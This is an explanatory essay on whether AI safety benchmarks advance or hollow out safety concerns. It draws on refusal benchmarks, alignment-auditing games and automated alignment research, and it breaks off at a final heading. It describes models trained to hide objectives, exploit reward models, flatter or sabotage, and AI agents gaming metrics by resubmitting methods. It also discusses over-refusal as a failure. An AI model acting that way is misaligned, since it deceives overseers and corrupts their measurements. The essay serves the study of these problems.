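# Does turning AI safety concerns into benchmark problems advance them or hollow them out?

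## What does it mean to turn a safety concern into a benchmark problem?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from a chatbot that coaches a fraudster or a future system that its makers can no longer control. Most of these concerns start out vague, and a common way to make one workable is to build a benchmark for it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, combined with a metric, that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. The metric summarizes successes and failures on the individual items as a single number.

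Researchers disagree about whether turning a safety concern into a benchmark problem advances it. Defenders say a shared test attracts people to the problem, gives them quick feedback and makes their results comparable. Critics reply that researchers end up studying whatever is easy to measure (the streetlight objection), and that a score stops tracking its goal once people compete to raise it (Goodhart's law). Both arguments depend on how the concern is converted into a score.

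### The common task method

Benchmarks took hold in AI partly because researchers had failed to deliver what they promised. DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department, had funded researchers who expected to solve translation or object recognition within a few months or years and came nowhere near it. The agency needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that in the late 1980s it settled on what is now called the Common Task Framework. The organizers publish training data, competitors all try to predict the same thing, and a referee scores their entries on data they have not seen. Speech and translation researchers used to get new experimental results about twice a year. With the framework, Raji and colleagues note, they could evaluate an experiment every hour.

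A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score. Freiesleben and Zezulka count it as a component of the benchmark, alongside the prediction problem, the data and the metric. That seems correct, because the leaderboard turns measurement into a contest, which changes how people treat the thing being measured.

### From a worry to a number

One safety concern is that an AI model might help people do harm, but nobody can directly observe whether a model has this property. Social scientists have long faced the same difficulty, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow their vocabulary in *Measurement and Fairness*. A person's socioeconomic status is a construct, a property that researchers care about but cannot observe. Income is a proxy for it, something they can observe and use in its place. The proxy ignores wealth, education and occupation, and income itself can be measured wrongly.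 For example, Britain's Universal Credit system added up each claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. If two monthly paydays fell inside the window, the system calculated the claimant's earnings as double and cut the benefit.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. This validity depends on the particular claim. The same test might be decent evidence that a model declines crude requests for bomb recipes but poor evidence that the model is safe.

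To test whether a model would help people do harm, benchmarks usually measure refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. This measure leaves out much of the original concern. A patient user can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, leaving the model nothing to refuse. A refusal also prevents very little if the same instructions are one web search away. And a model that declined every request would get a perfect refusal score but be useless. An aggregate refusal rate mixes two kinds of failure, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) separates over-refusal, where a model declines a benign request, from harmful compliance, where it produces unsafe content.

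Researchers often make this first choice without writing it down. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that people in machine learning tend to go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument, with little explicit definition in between. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78% of the articles did define what their benchmarks measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example.

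The next step is to define the task, which here means a list of prompts. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built one of the more careful lists for *SORRY-Bench*. They merged the categories of ten earlier datasets, split up vague ones such as "illegal activities", and had the language model GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into the new categories. Four of them went through the prompts that didn't fit and revised the categories until all four saw no need for further changes. The final list has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 topics, which include fraud, self-harm, animal-related crimes and legal advice.

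A topic missing from the list cannot affect the score, and each topic's share of the prompts matters too. In the ten earlier datasets, prompts about self-harm were about a third as common as prompts about fraud, so a model could do badly on self-harm with little effect on its score. Xie and colleagues fixed this by giving every topic equal weight. Equal weighting is also a debatable judgment about harm, because declining to give legal advice now counts as much as declining to give instructions for self-harm.

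A fixed list of prompts also fixes their wording. All 440 prompts are plain commands. When the team rewrote them in 20 other ways (such as questions, slang, misspellings, cipher and Tamil), producing 8,800 more prompts, models' willingness to comply changed significantly. Many benchmarks never check for effects like this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% used fixed, predefined data and 68% relied on single-turn exchanges, in which the user sends one message and the model answers once.

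*SORRY-Bench* then uses a second language model to classify each answer as fulfillment or refusal. An answer counts as fulfillment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology. Everything else counts as refusal, including an answer that begins cheerfully but offers nothing useful. A model too weak to carry out a harmful instruction therefore gets the same mark as one that declined it. To check the judges, the team collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that small models trained on such labels reached over 80% agreement with people. That is good enough for a rough comparison of models, but less adequate for determining whether a model fails 1% of the time or 3%.

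A yes-or-no refusal label also cannot record an answer that hedges and then helps a little. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts kept the task the same and varied the target, from a harmless human protein up to a dual-use one, meaning one with both legitimate and dangerous applications, such as a toxin. On the dual-use prompts, nine of 18 leading models gave this kind of hedged, partial help. Refusal rates over all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing risky prompts from benign ones but ranked seventh by refusal rate. The researchers work at a company and worry mainly that refusals obstruct legitimate biology, which gave them a reason to look for this problem, but the two rankings differ whether or not one shares that worry.

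The last step is to average over all the prompts, and the average makes sense as a measure of refusal only if the prompts all measure the same tendency. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, checked this on HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests with a public leaderboard run from Stanford University. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal. On three, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the scores could barely separate the models. Scores on the fourth, HarmBench, still varied somewhat. If a single tendency explained the HarmBench results, one number per model and the difficulty of each prompt should predict which prompts the model passes.

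The researchers fitted that single-number account to results from 81 models on 398 prompts. They compared it with an account that gives each model three numbers: one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On results held back from the fitting, the prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.322 for the best single-number version and 0.258 for the three-number version. The copyright prompts explain much of the gap. Whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. Without those prompts, separating direct requests from scenarios still reduced the error, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The case against a single "refusal" score is therefore strong for HarmBench as HELM Safety runs it, but much weaker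 for a version without the copyright prompts.

What remains is the gap between the score and the harm. Yu and colleagues call the usual structure a proxy of a proxy, since prompts stand in for dangerous situations and labels on the answers stand in for consequences. They give a simple correction for one part of the problem:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries in that category}$$

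Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of test prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). But hateful requests appear almost three times as often in a collection of real chats. By the formula, the model would let through about one self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one hateful request in every 15,000, a sixfold difference. These estimates don't measure how much damage an answer does, or to whom.

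### Two attempts to make the worries researchable

The move from worry to research problem has a history, and two papers did a lot to shape it. In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that such scenarios invited speculation without precision, and that researchers would get further by describing accidents in terms of ordinary machine learning. They proposed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

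- avoiding side effects (it knocks over a vase because that route is quicker);
- avoiding reward hacking (rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision);
- scalable oversight (it must decide what to throw away, and people can check its decisions only occasionally);
- safe exploration (it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet);
- robustness to distributional shift (habits from the office prove dangerous on a factory floor).

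Each problem came with suggested experiments. The paper also acknowledges that the translation is easy to get wrong. For example, a robot penalized for any difference between a room's current and starting states, in order to prevent side effects, would try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five definitions to real-world cases and looked for aspects of each case that the existing frameworks handle poorly.

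Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, proposed a new division of safety problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Their four areas were robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden behavior), alignment (building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks). They called these problems "ready for research", and for robustness in particular they asked for new benchmarks that would push systems to their breaking points. They were also already aware of a version of the critics' objection. They noted that most work on attacks against image classifiers assumed an attacker who could change each picture only by a small amount under a particular mathematical measure of distance. They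 granted that simplified problems help drive progress, but advised colleagues not to rely too heavily on any one of them.

Neither paper says much about how to tell later whether a restated problem has drifted from the concern behind it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two approaches, reasoning down from large risks to technical subproblems and patching flaws in existing systems, and drift is possible with either.

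### Telling an advance from a hollowing out

Three waves of academic work provide a track record. In each, the number of papers on one formulation of a concern grew rapidly. Work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail, grew from about 2014, after researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Work on fairness grew from about 2016, when the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Work on preference alignment, training models to give the outputs people prefer, grew fastest from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic published methods for training chat assistants on people's choices between answers.

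Turning a safety concern into a benchmark problem advances it if systems come to cause less of the harm that people originally worried about, under the conditions they had in mind. It also advances the concern if researchers come to understand the failure well enough to predict when it happens, even if nobody can yet prevent it. A benchmark that exposes a hundred bad defenses makes this second kind of advance. The signs of hollowing out are that scores rise on the old test but stay flat on new ones, researchers routinely use the concern's name to mean the score, and they stop working on the parts that the dataset left out. A single wave of benchmark work can easily show some of both.

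Four tests help sort this out. The first three roughly follow the chain of inferences that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, from a score to performance on new data of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, then to the task in general.

1. Did the gains survive re-measurement? Someone writes a fresh set of items by the original recipe, or attacks the system harder, and scores it again. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous image recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and adds that they are less stable when a benchmark for language models combines many tasks. For safety a ranking is often too little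 anyway. Knowing which of two models refuses more harmful requests does not settle whether either refuses enough.

2. Did the gains transfer? A method that raises refusal on typed commands might do nothing in a long conversation, in another language, or when the model is operating software instead of answering questions.

3. Did the original concern shrink or become better understood? This calls for evidence from outside the benchmark, such as incidents, audits of deployed systems, or an explanation of the failure that holds up in new cases. Such evidence is scarcer than scores, and a fall in incidents may have causes unrelated to the research.

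4. What did the benchmark leave out? An omission does little damage while other researchers are working on the missing part. It does more when the benchmark draws them away, or when a company or regulator treats the score as covering the whole concern.

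## Why might a benchmark help people make progress on a safety concern?

People who try to make language models run faster measure how much text a system produces per second and how long users wait for it, and a change that improves those numbers is probably progress. Sam Marks (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that alignment research has no such numbers. Alignment researchers want AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend, but they struggle to say what would count as getting closer. Marks thinks that if a method stopped a model from writing code that cheats on its tests, but the model still flattered its users, researchers would need to know how the method works before they could call it progress.

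### The tractability argument

Marks lists what this costs the field, and the list amounts to an argument for a shared score.

Marks writes that a research project by default gets a single yes-or-no signal, which is whether people like the paper once it is out. With a benchmark score they trusted, researchers could find out halfway through that a method was failing and drop it.

Without a shared benchmark, researchers working separately also can't compare their methods. Several groups have looked for small disturbances to a model's internal activity that trigger unusual behavior, such as revealing something it would normally suppress. But each group used a test built for its own technique, so nobody can easily tell which technique works best or whether the research is making progress.

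When researchers can't state their field's problems, the field has trouble recruiting, and the junior researchers who do join are unsure what to work on. (Some researchers in adversarial robustness call for simpler, measurable problems for similar reasons.) People in the field also end up following a few leaders, who have limited time to advise projects and who disagree with one another, so some of them must be wrong. It is also hard to tell which of the big research efforts are working. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, might deserve far more money or far less, and without a measurement, researchers argue about which.

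Almost any common test would speed up feedback and make results comparable. It would probably also attract people, although they might then neglect harder problems. The claim about leaders is less certain because, in a small field, they will often be the ones who choose the test. A newcomer with a high score can prove them wrong about a method, but not about whether the test was worth passing. A score identifies good research bets only if the test resembles the concern.

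### Scoring an auditor's tools

Marks proposes a specific score for alignment auditing. An auditor investigates a model for hidden goals or unintended behavior, and usually cannot tell what they missed. Researchers address this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other people try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It learned to do whatever it believed those programs would rate highly, and to keep this secret. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

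People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts to produce reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can take their place. The main one, an investigator, chats with the suspect model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

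One of the two other agents writes a test for a behavior that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other agent holds hundreds of probing conversations. It surfaced seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person then had to read through many suspicious transcripts.

An agent can start the same game from the same blank state repeatedly, so a researcher can run it with and without a new tool and compare the success rates. Marks proposes defining an auditing researcher's job as building tools that make auditing agents succeed more often on a standard set of test models. For example, some researchers who develop ways to compare two versions of a model mostly check their methods by seeing whether the differences look plausible. Marks would have them test whether their tool helps an agent discover that a model trained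 on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

Marks claims only that this is the right kind of measure. In August 2025 there was one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and Anthropic had used it both to develop its agents and to evaluate them, which Marks calls "a massive no-no". On that model, interpretability tools and a search tool for training data helped most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment.

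A larger test soon complicated that conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), Marks among them, built 56 test models for *AuditBench* using 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent played 16 games against every model with each set of tools. Under a generous rule, the agent won a game if any of its ten guesses was right.

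With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts, fed these to the suspect model, and returned all the answers, without using the suspect's internals. The most effective of these asked the suspect to continue raw text instead of replying in a chat, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Interpretability and related tools that work on a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on the models with stronger training against confession. One of these tools, which steers the model's internal activity toward honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

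The two studies used different agents and suspect models, and the later one offered no way to search the training data, so it doesn't refute the earlier one. It does support Marks's claim that a score can help people judge their bets, because within about seven months researchers had published quantitative evidence against a favored approach. But if the field had relied only on the 2025 test model, it might have invested in the wrong tools.

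### Test models and the cases people fear

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous cases. Current models conceal information poorly, so an auditor can uncover much of it with clever prompting. Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, researchers could spend years raising the score with techniques that fail on those systems.

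Later results do little to remove this worry. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* are elaborate ways of prompting. On the hardest quarter of its models, which were trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, where a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. However, the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

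Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, argued in reply to Marks that the test models matter much more than the agents. Roger expected most techniques to work either almost always or almost never on a given model, and to vary widely between models. A tool that raises an agent's success from 50% to 60% would matter less than one that clearly works on a kind of model where no other tool does. The large differences between kinds of model in *AuditBench* support Roger's expectation.

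Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good clues when tested alone but didn't help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text continuation, the agent never used it. These results are evidence against Roger's view, which he also held, that researchers could learn most of what they needed by trying the tools themselves, without running full audits.

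Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that the hidden-objective model took 8 to 12 person-months, perhaps 30% of which went into getting one new training technique to work, and that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 person-months. *AuditBench* made its 56 models with a simpler, largely automated process that trained each behavior in directly, and it acknowledges that this may make the behaviors easier to find. In the hidden-objective model, some bad behaviors emerged from the hidden goal without anyone training them in, which is closer to what people fear.

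As a partial remedy, Marks suggests adding models whose flaws nobody implanted. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Researchers could check whether an agent would have caught this before release. That would make the test more realistic but cover only flaws that people have already found.

### Can a metric recognize a new idea?

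The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach and called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argues that great science creates new concepts, and that earlier metrics can't compare theories built on those concepts with the theories they replace. Biologists before Darwin could list things they didn't understand, but predicting which ones evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with evolution. Ngo thinks this matters especially for AI because machine learning researchers already measure progress by rising numbers and produce systems that nobody can explain, and alignment research is supposed to explain them.

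Ngo also sees most of the costs on Marks's list as signs of a healthy field. Junior researchers are unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and giving them false confidence would make their work worse. Good scientists can judge a project without waiting for their colleagues' verdict, because every experiment gives them feedback. A field whose ideas are changing quickly will be hard for outsiders to enter.

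Marks replied that the way to validate an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. Physicists in 1945 proved that they understood the atom by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. This is a good answer to the charge that measurement and understanding are opposed, but a weaker defense of choosing the measure in advance, because physicists didn't discover fission by competing over explosions per gram. Marks accepts that new concepts can change which problems are important, and that problems chosen beforehand may no longer matter.

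Success at auditing leaves more room for new ideas than many metrics would, because it depends on whether the investigator found the flaw, not on how. Someone with a new theory of how models acquire goals could build a tool from it and test that tool against the existing ones. But if the theory implied that researchers were implanting the wrong kinds of flaw, it could be right and still earn no points.

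Ngo and Marks agree that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. Marks says the same of badly chosen problems without a metric, and denies wanting metrics everywhere. The post defends one metric, and Marks invited Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. Ngo answered that any proxy someone designs now will be bad, given the nature of the problem. So they disagree mainly about whether anyone yet understands misalignment well enough to write a good test for it. Ngo's doubt seems reasonable for hidden goals in future systems, but it is less convincing for failures that people can already observe.

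### What agents can do with a score

Many such failures already have benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used benchmarks for ten of them, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), to study how much a good score is worth. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one, train a small open model for about half an hour, receive a score, and post the result for the other agents to build on.

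Three to five benchmarks contributed to each score. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$th root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by mastering only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

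The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all the gains also appeared in tests with Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model to provoke bad behavior.

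For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison was uneven. The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat.

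But that unevenness matters for the tractability argument, because the agents had round after round of the feedback that Marks says alignment researchers lack. A shortage of good starting ideas apparently didn't limit them, since agents told to begin from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. No human had the same chance to iterate, so the study can't determine how much of the agents' lead came from feedback rather than ability. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

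Agents again outperformed human researchers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), this time on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The approach has also worked on a larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten failures together. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This comparison somewhat favors the agent, because it was trying to raise the model's Petri score, while Anthropic's training had broader aims.

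Much of this depended on the benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalize. The researchers also flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Agents of this kind also can't work on a failure that has no benchmark.

### Judging research without a score

Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what is worth trying, and no experiment can quickly show whether they chose well. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure this skill in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

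Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. To get usable answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a rater felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another expert would agree with the rater on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and the others did no better than chance.

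Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even a score of 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. The models that didn't beat chance included some released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

The 77% figure applies only to pairs selected because somebody had a clear opinion about them, and the experts would do much worse on the full set. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that both people and models could do better with more time.

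The labels also record researchers' preferences rather than which projects would have succeeded. Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but disagreements about importance might persist even then. *TastyBench* (2025), an earlier attempt, avoided expert opinion by using the speed at which papers collect citations, but it acknowledges that this is probably a flawed proxy.

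### Is choosing the measure the scarce skill?

If agents can raise many scores for a few dollars an hour, deciding which scores to raise becomes relatively more valuable. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for methods, and people to refine what the agents find. Choosing a good benchmark also takes more than knowing the subject. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes several automated projects by a team at Arcadia Impact. In one, a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In another, the agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately.

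Nobody has directly measured how well people or models choose measures. *TASTE* covers a related skill, judging proposals, and experts weren't reliably good at it. Parts of the job are already being automated. In 2025, Anthropic's agents could usually write a working test once a person had named the behavior to look for. The scarce skills are probably just knowing which behavior to name and recognizing when a test is too unlike the situation people are worried about. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring.

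Mistakes at this stage could also become harder to catch as agents take over more of the research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which agents gradually take over alignment research and assemble the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. They argue that this evidence could persuade researchers to trust a badly misaligned system even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. On tasks that people can't judge reliably, an honest mistake can pass every check they know how to do.

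## Do researchers end up working on what is easy to measure?

A benchmark can measure its target accurately and still do harm if it draws researchers away from a more important problem. The streetlight objection is that researchers choose problems that are easy to study over those whose solutions would do the most to reduce the original concern. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

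Goodhart's law concerns a later stage, when people have settled on a measure and compete to raise it. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a benchmark perfectly measured how often chatbots insult their users, and nobody cheated. If insults were a tiny part of the danger from AI and half the field worked on them, the streetlight objection would still apply. A field could also pick the right problem and then make its measure unreliable by competing for higher scores. Fresh test items and better judges help against Goodhart's law but don't correct a poor choice of problem.

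### How accurate information can narrow a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that sensible people with accurate information can end up searching in the wrong place. In its mathematical model, each member of a group chooses a project, sees the results of every project tried, and then chooses again. A project has a low, medium or high payoff, and people who pick the same one each receive its full value. Anyone who tries an unknown project therefore takes the risk alone, while everyone benefits from the information.

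If nobody knows any project's payoff at the start, people try different projects and the group finds the best one available. But if everyone learns in advance that one project has a medium payoff, each person may do better on average by choosing it twice than by trying an unknown project. If they all do so, nobody explores the other projects, and the group can end up worse off than if it had known nothing.

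The researchers tested this on groups of people choosing among five options. Revealing a medium-value option cut the groups' payoffs by 5% and their chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a low-value option made no significant difference, and revealing a high-value one helped.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than if all the early candidates had looked poor. A moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. The two groups of diseases might have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second analysis. Genes shared with mice are cheaper to study, which leads scientists to examine them early whether or not they are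 promising. The analysis used this fact and supported the same conclusion.

A benchmark with steadily rising scores resembles the medium-value project because it offers researchers a fairly safe route to a publication. But the players were in a better position, because they knew what the medium-value project was worth. Safety researchers seldom find out how much a project reduced the danger, so they could all settle on a low-value problem and believe it was a good one.

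### Wentworth's case against the field

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth's postmortem on the field, starts from this premise and discusses how the field got into this state. The essay does not defend the premise, which Wentworth says would take hundreds of pages, but refers doubters to earlier writing.

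Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can check is misleading. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something but can hardly tell whether it matters. Over time, a field that works this way fills up with people like Bob.

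AI companies select safety views in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety expert makes racing sound acceptable.

Wentworth also describes how a researcher's own thinking can lead her away from a hard problem. Carol, a third newcomer, realizes that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Feedback would then fail exactly when something had gone wrong. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could manage without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and turns to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by telling herself that a simplified version is still useful or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

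The essay's conclusion is mainly about recruitment. Wentworth blames the field's reliance on effective altruism student clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth would prefer people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, working in a community mostly separate from the current one.

The story of Alice and Bob is plausible, and a benchmark would strengthen the selection by giving Bob a number to show his funders. But the same selection would happen whether Bob's work was worthless or vital, and Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones. So the story is a good reason not to take a field's enthusiasm as evidence that its work matters, but not an independent reason to think it doesn't. Carol's story is even weaker, because a researcher who had chosen well would give many of the same justifications.

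*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the selection argument to machine learning as a whole. A researcher with an unusual idea has to compete against methods that others have spent years tuning to the existing tests. In the late 1990s, many researchers turned away from neural networks because support vector machines scored better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, once people had faster chips and more data.

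That history is only partly a case against benchmarks, because although they delayed neural networks, success on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 brought neural networks back. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that benchmarks will help safety as much, because nobody has established that scores track real progress on alignment as they did on capability. They would keep benchmarks but add long-term funding and protected venues for work that can't be compared on a leaderboard.

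### Can anyone work on the hard problems directly?

One critic, reviewing Wentworth's essay a year after it came out, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just researchers sensibly prioritizing tractable problems. The main argument for this view is that many of the "core hard problems" are observations that nobody can work on directly. For example, people don't know what is going on inside large neural networks, and they can't tell from a superhuman system's output whether its consequences will be good. These observations may be true, but a researcher can't learn from them what to try or what would count as a solution.

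Unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A researcher can attempt this, fail, and learn something from the failure. One view is that people make progress on hard problems by turning them into tractable ones, such as unlearning, and changing direction when a version turns out to be irrelevant.

Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard, so many of them must be wrong. Someone who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on a dead end. Defenders of tractable work suspect that such stubbornness has set back alignment about as much as streetlighting has. Their example is decision theory, the study of rational choice, which used to make up a large share of the field. Even that emphasis may have been partly streetlighting, because decision theory was the easiest problem to hire for.

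The proposed remedy also has problems. The critical reviewer notes that Wentworth misjudged the technical background of people in MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. Commenters had pointed out that many of them already have physics doctorates or professional technical experience. If they also choose easy problems over important ones, incentives are a more likely cause than a lack of skill.

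Leo Gao, another AI researcher, replied that most work in any field is bad, often predictably so, and that fields advance anyway because a few people do good work. Neural networks led to today's language models, even though skeptics used to dismiss them as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence. Wentworth answered that in alignment, the bad work also attracts the most followers. Gao pointed out that this had been true of language models too, since many academics ignored or disliked the papers that turned out to matter most.

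The point about observations is a strong reply to anyone who wants every researcher to tackle the hardest problem directly, but it doesn't justify any particular benchmark, because a simplification can remove what made the problem hard. If Carol assumes that her sensors are reliable, she may make rapid progress on a problem that has little to do with tampering. Wentworth suggested asking whether work is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem. The test is reasonable, but it requires guessing what the rest of the solution will look like.

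A more favorable reviewer of the essay objected to its picture of alignment as one big problem that people must face without flinching. The reviewer argued that researchers with good taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity, which is close to Ngo's argument that great science creates new concepts.

### Numbers that would settle the dispute

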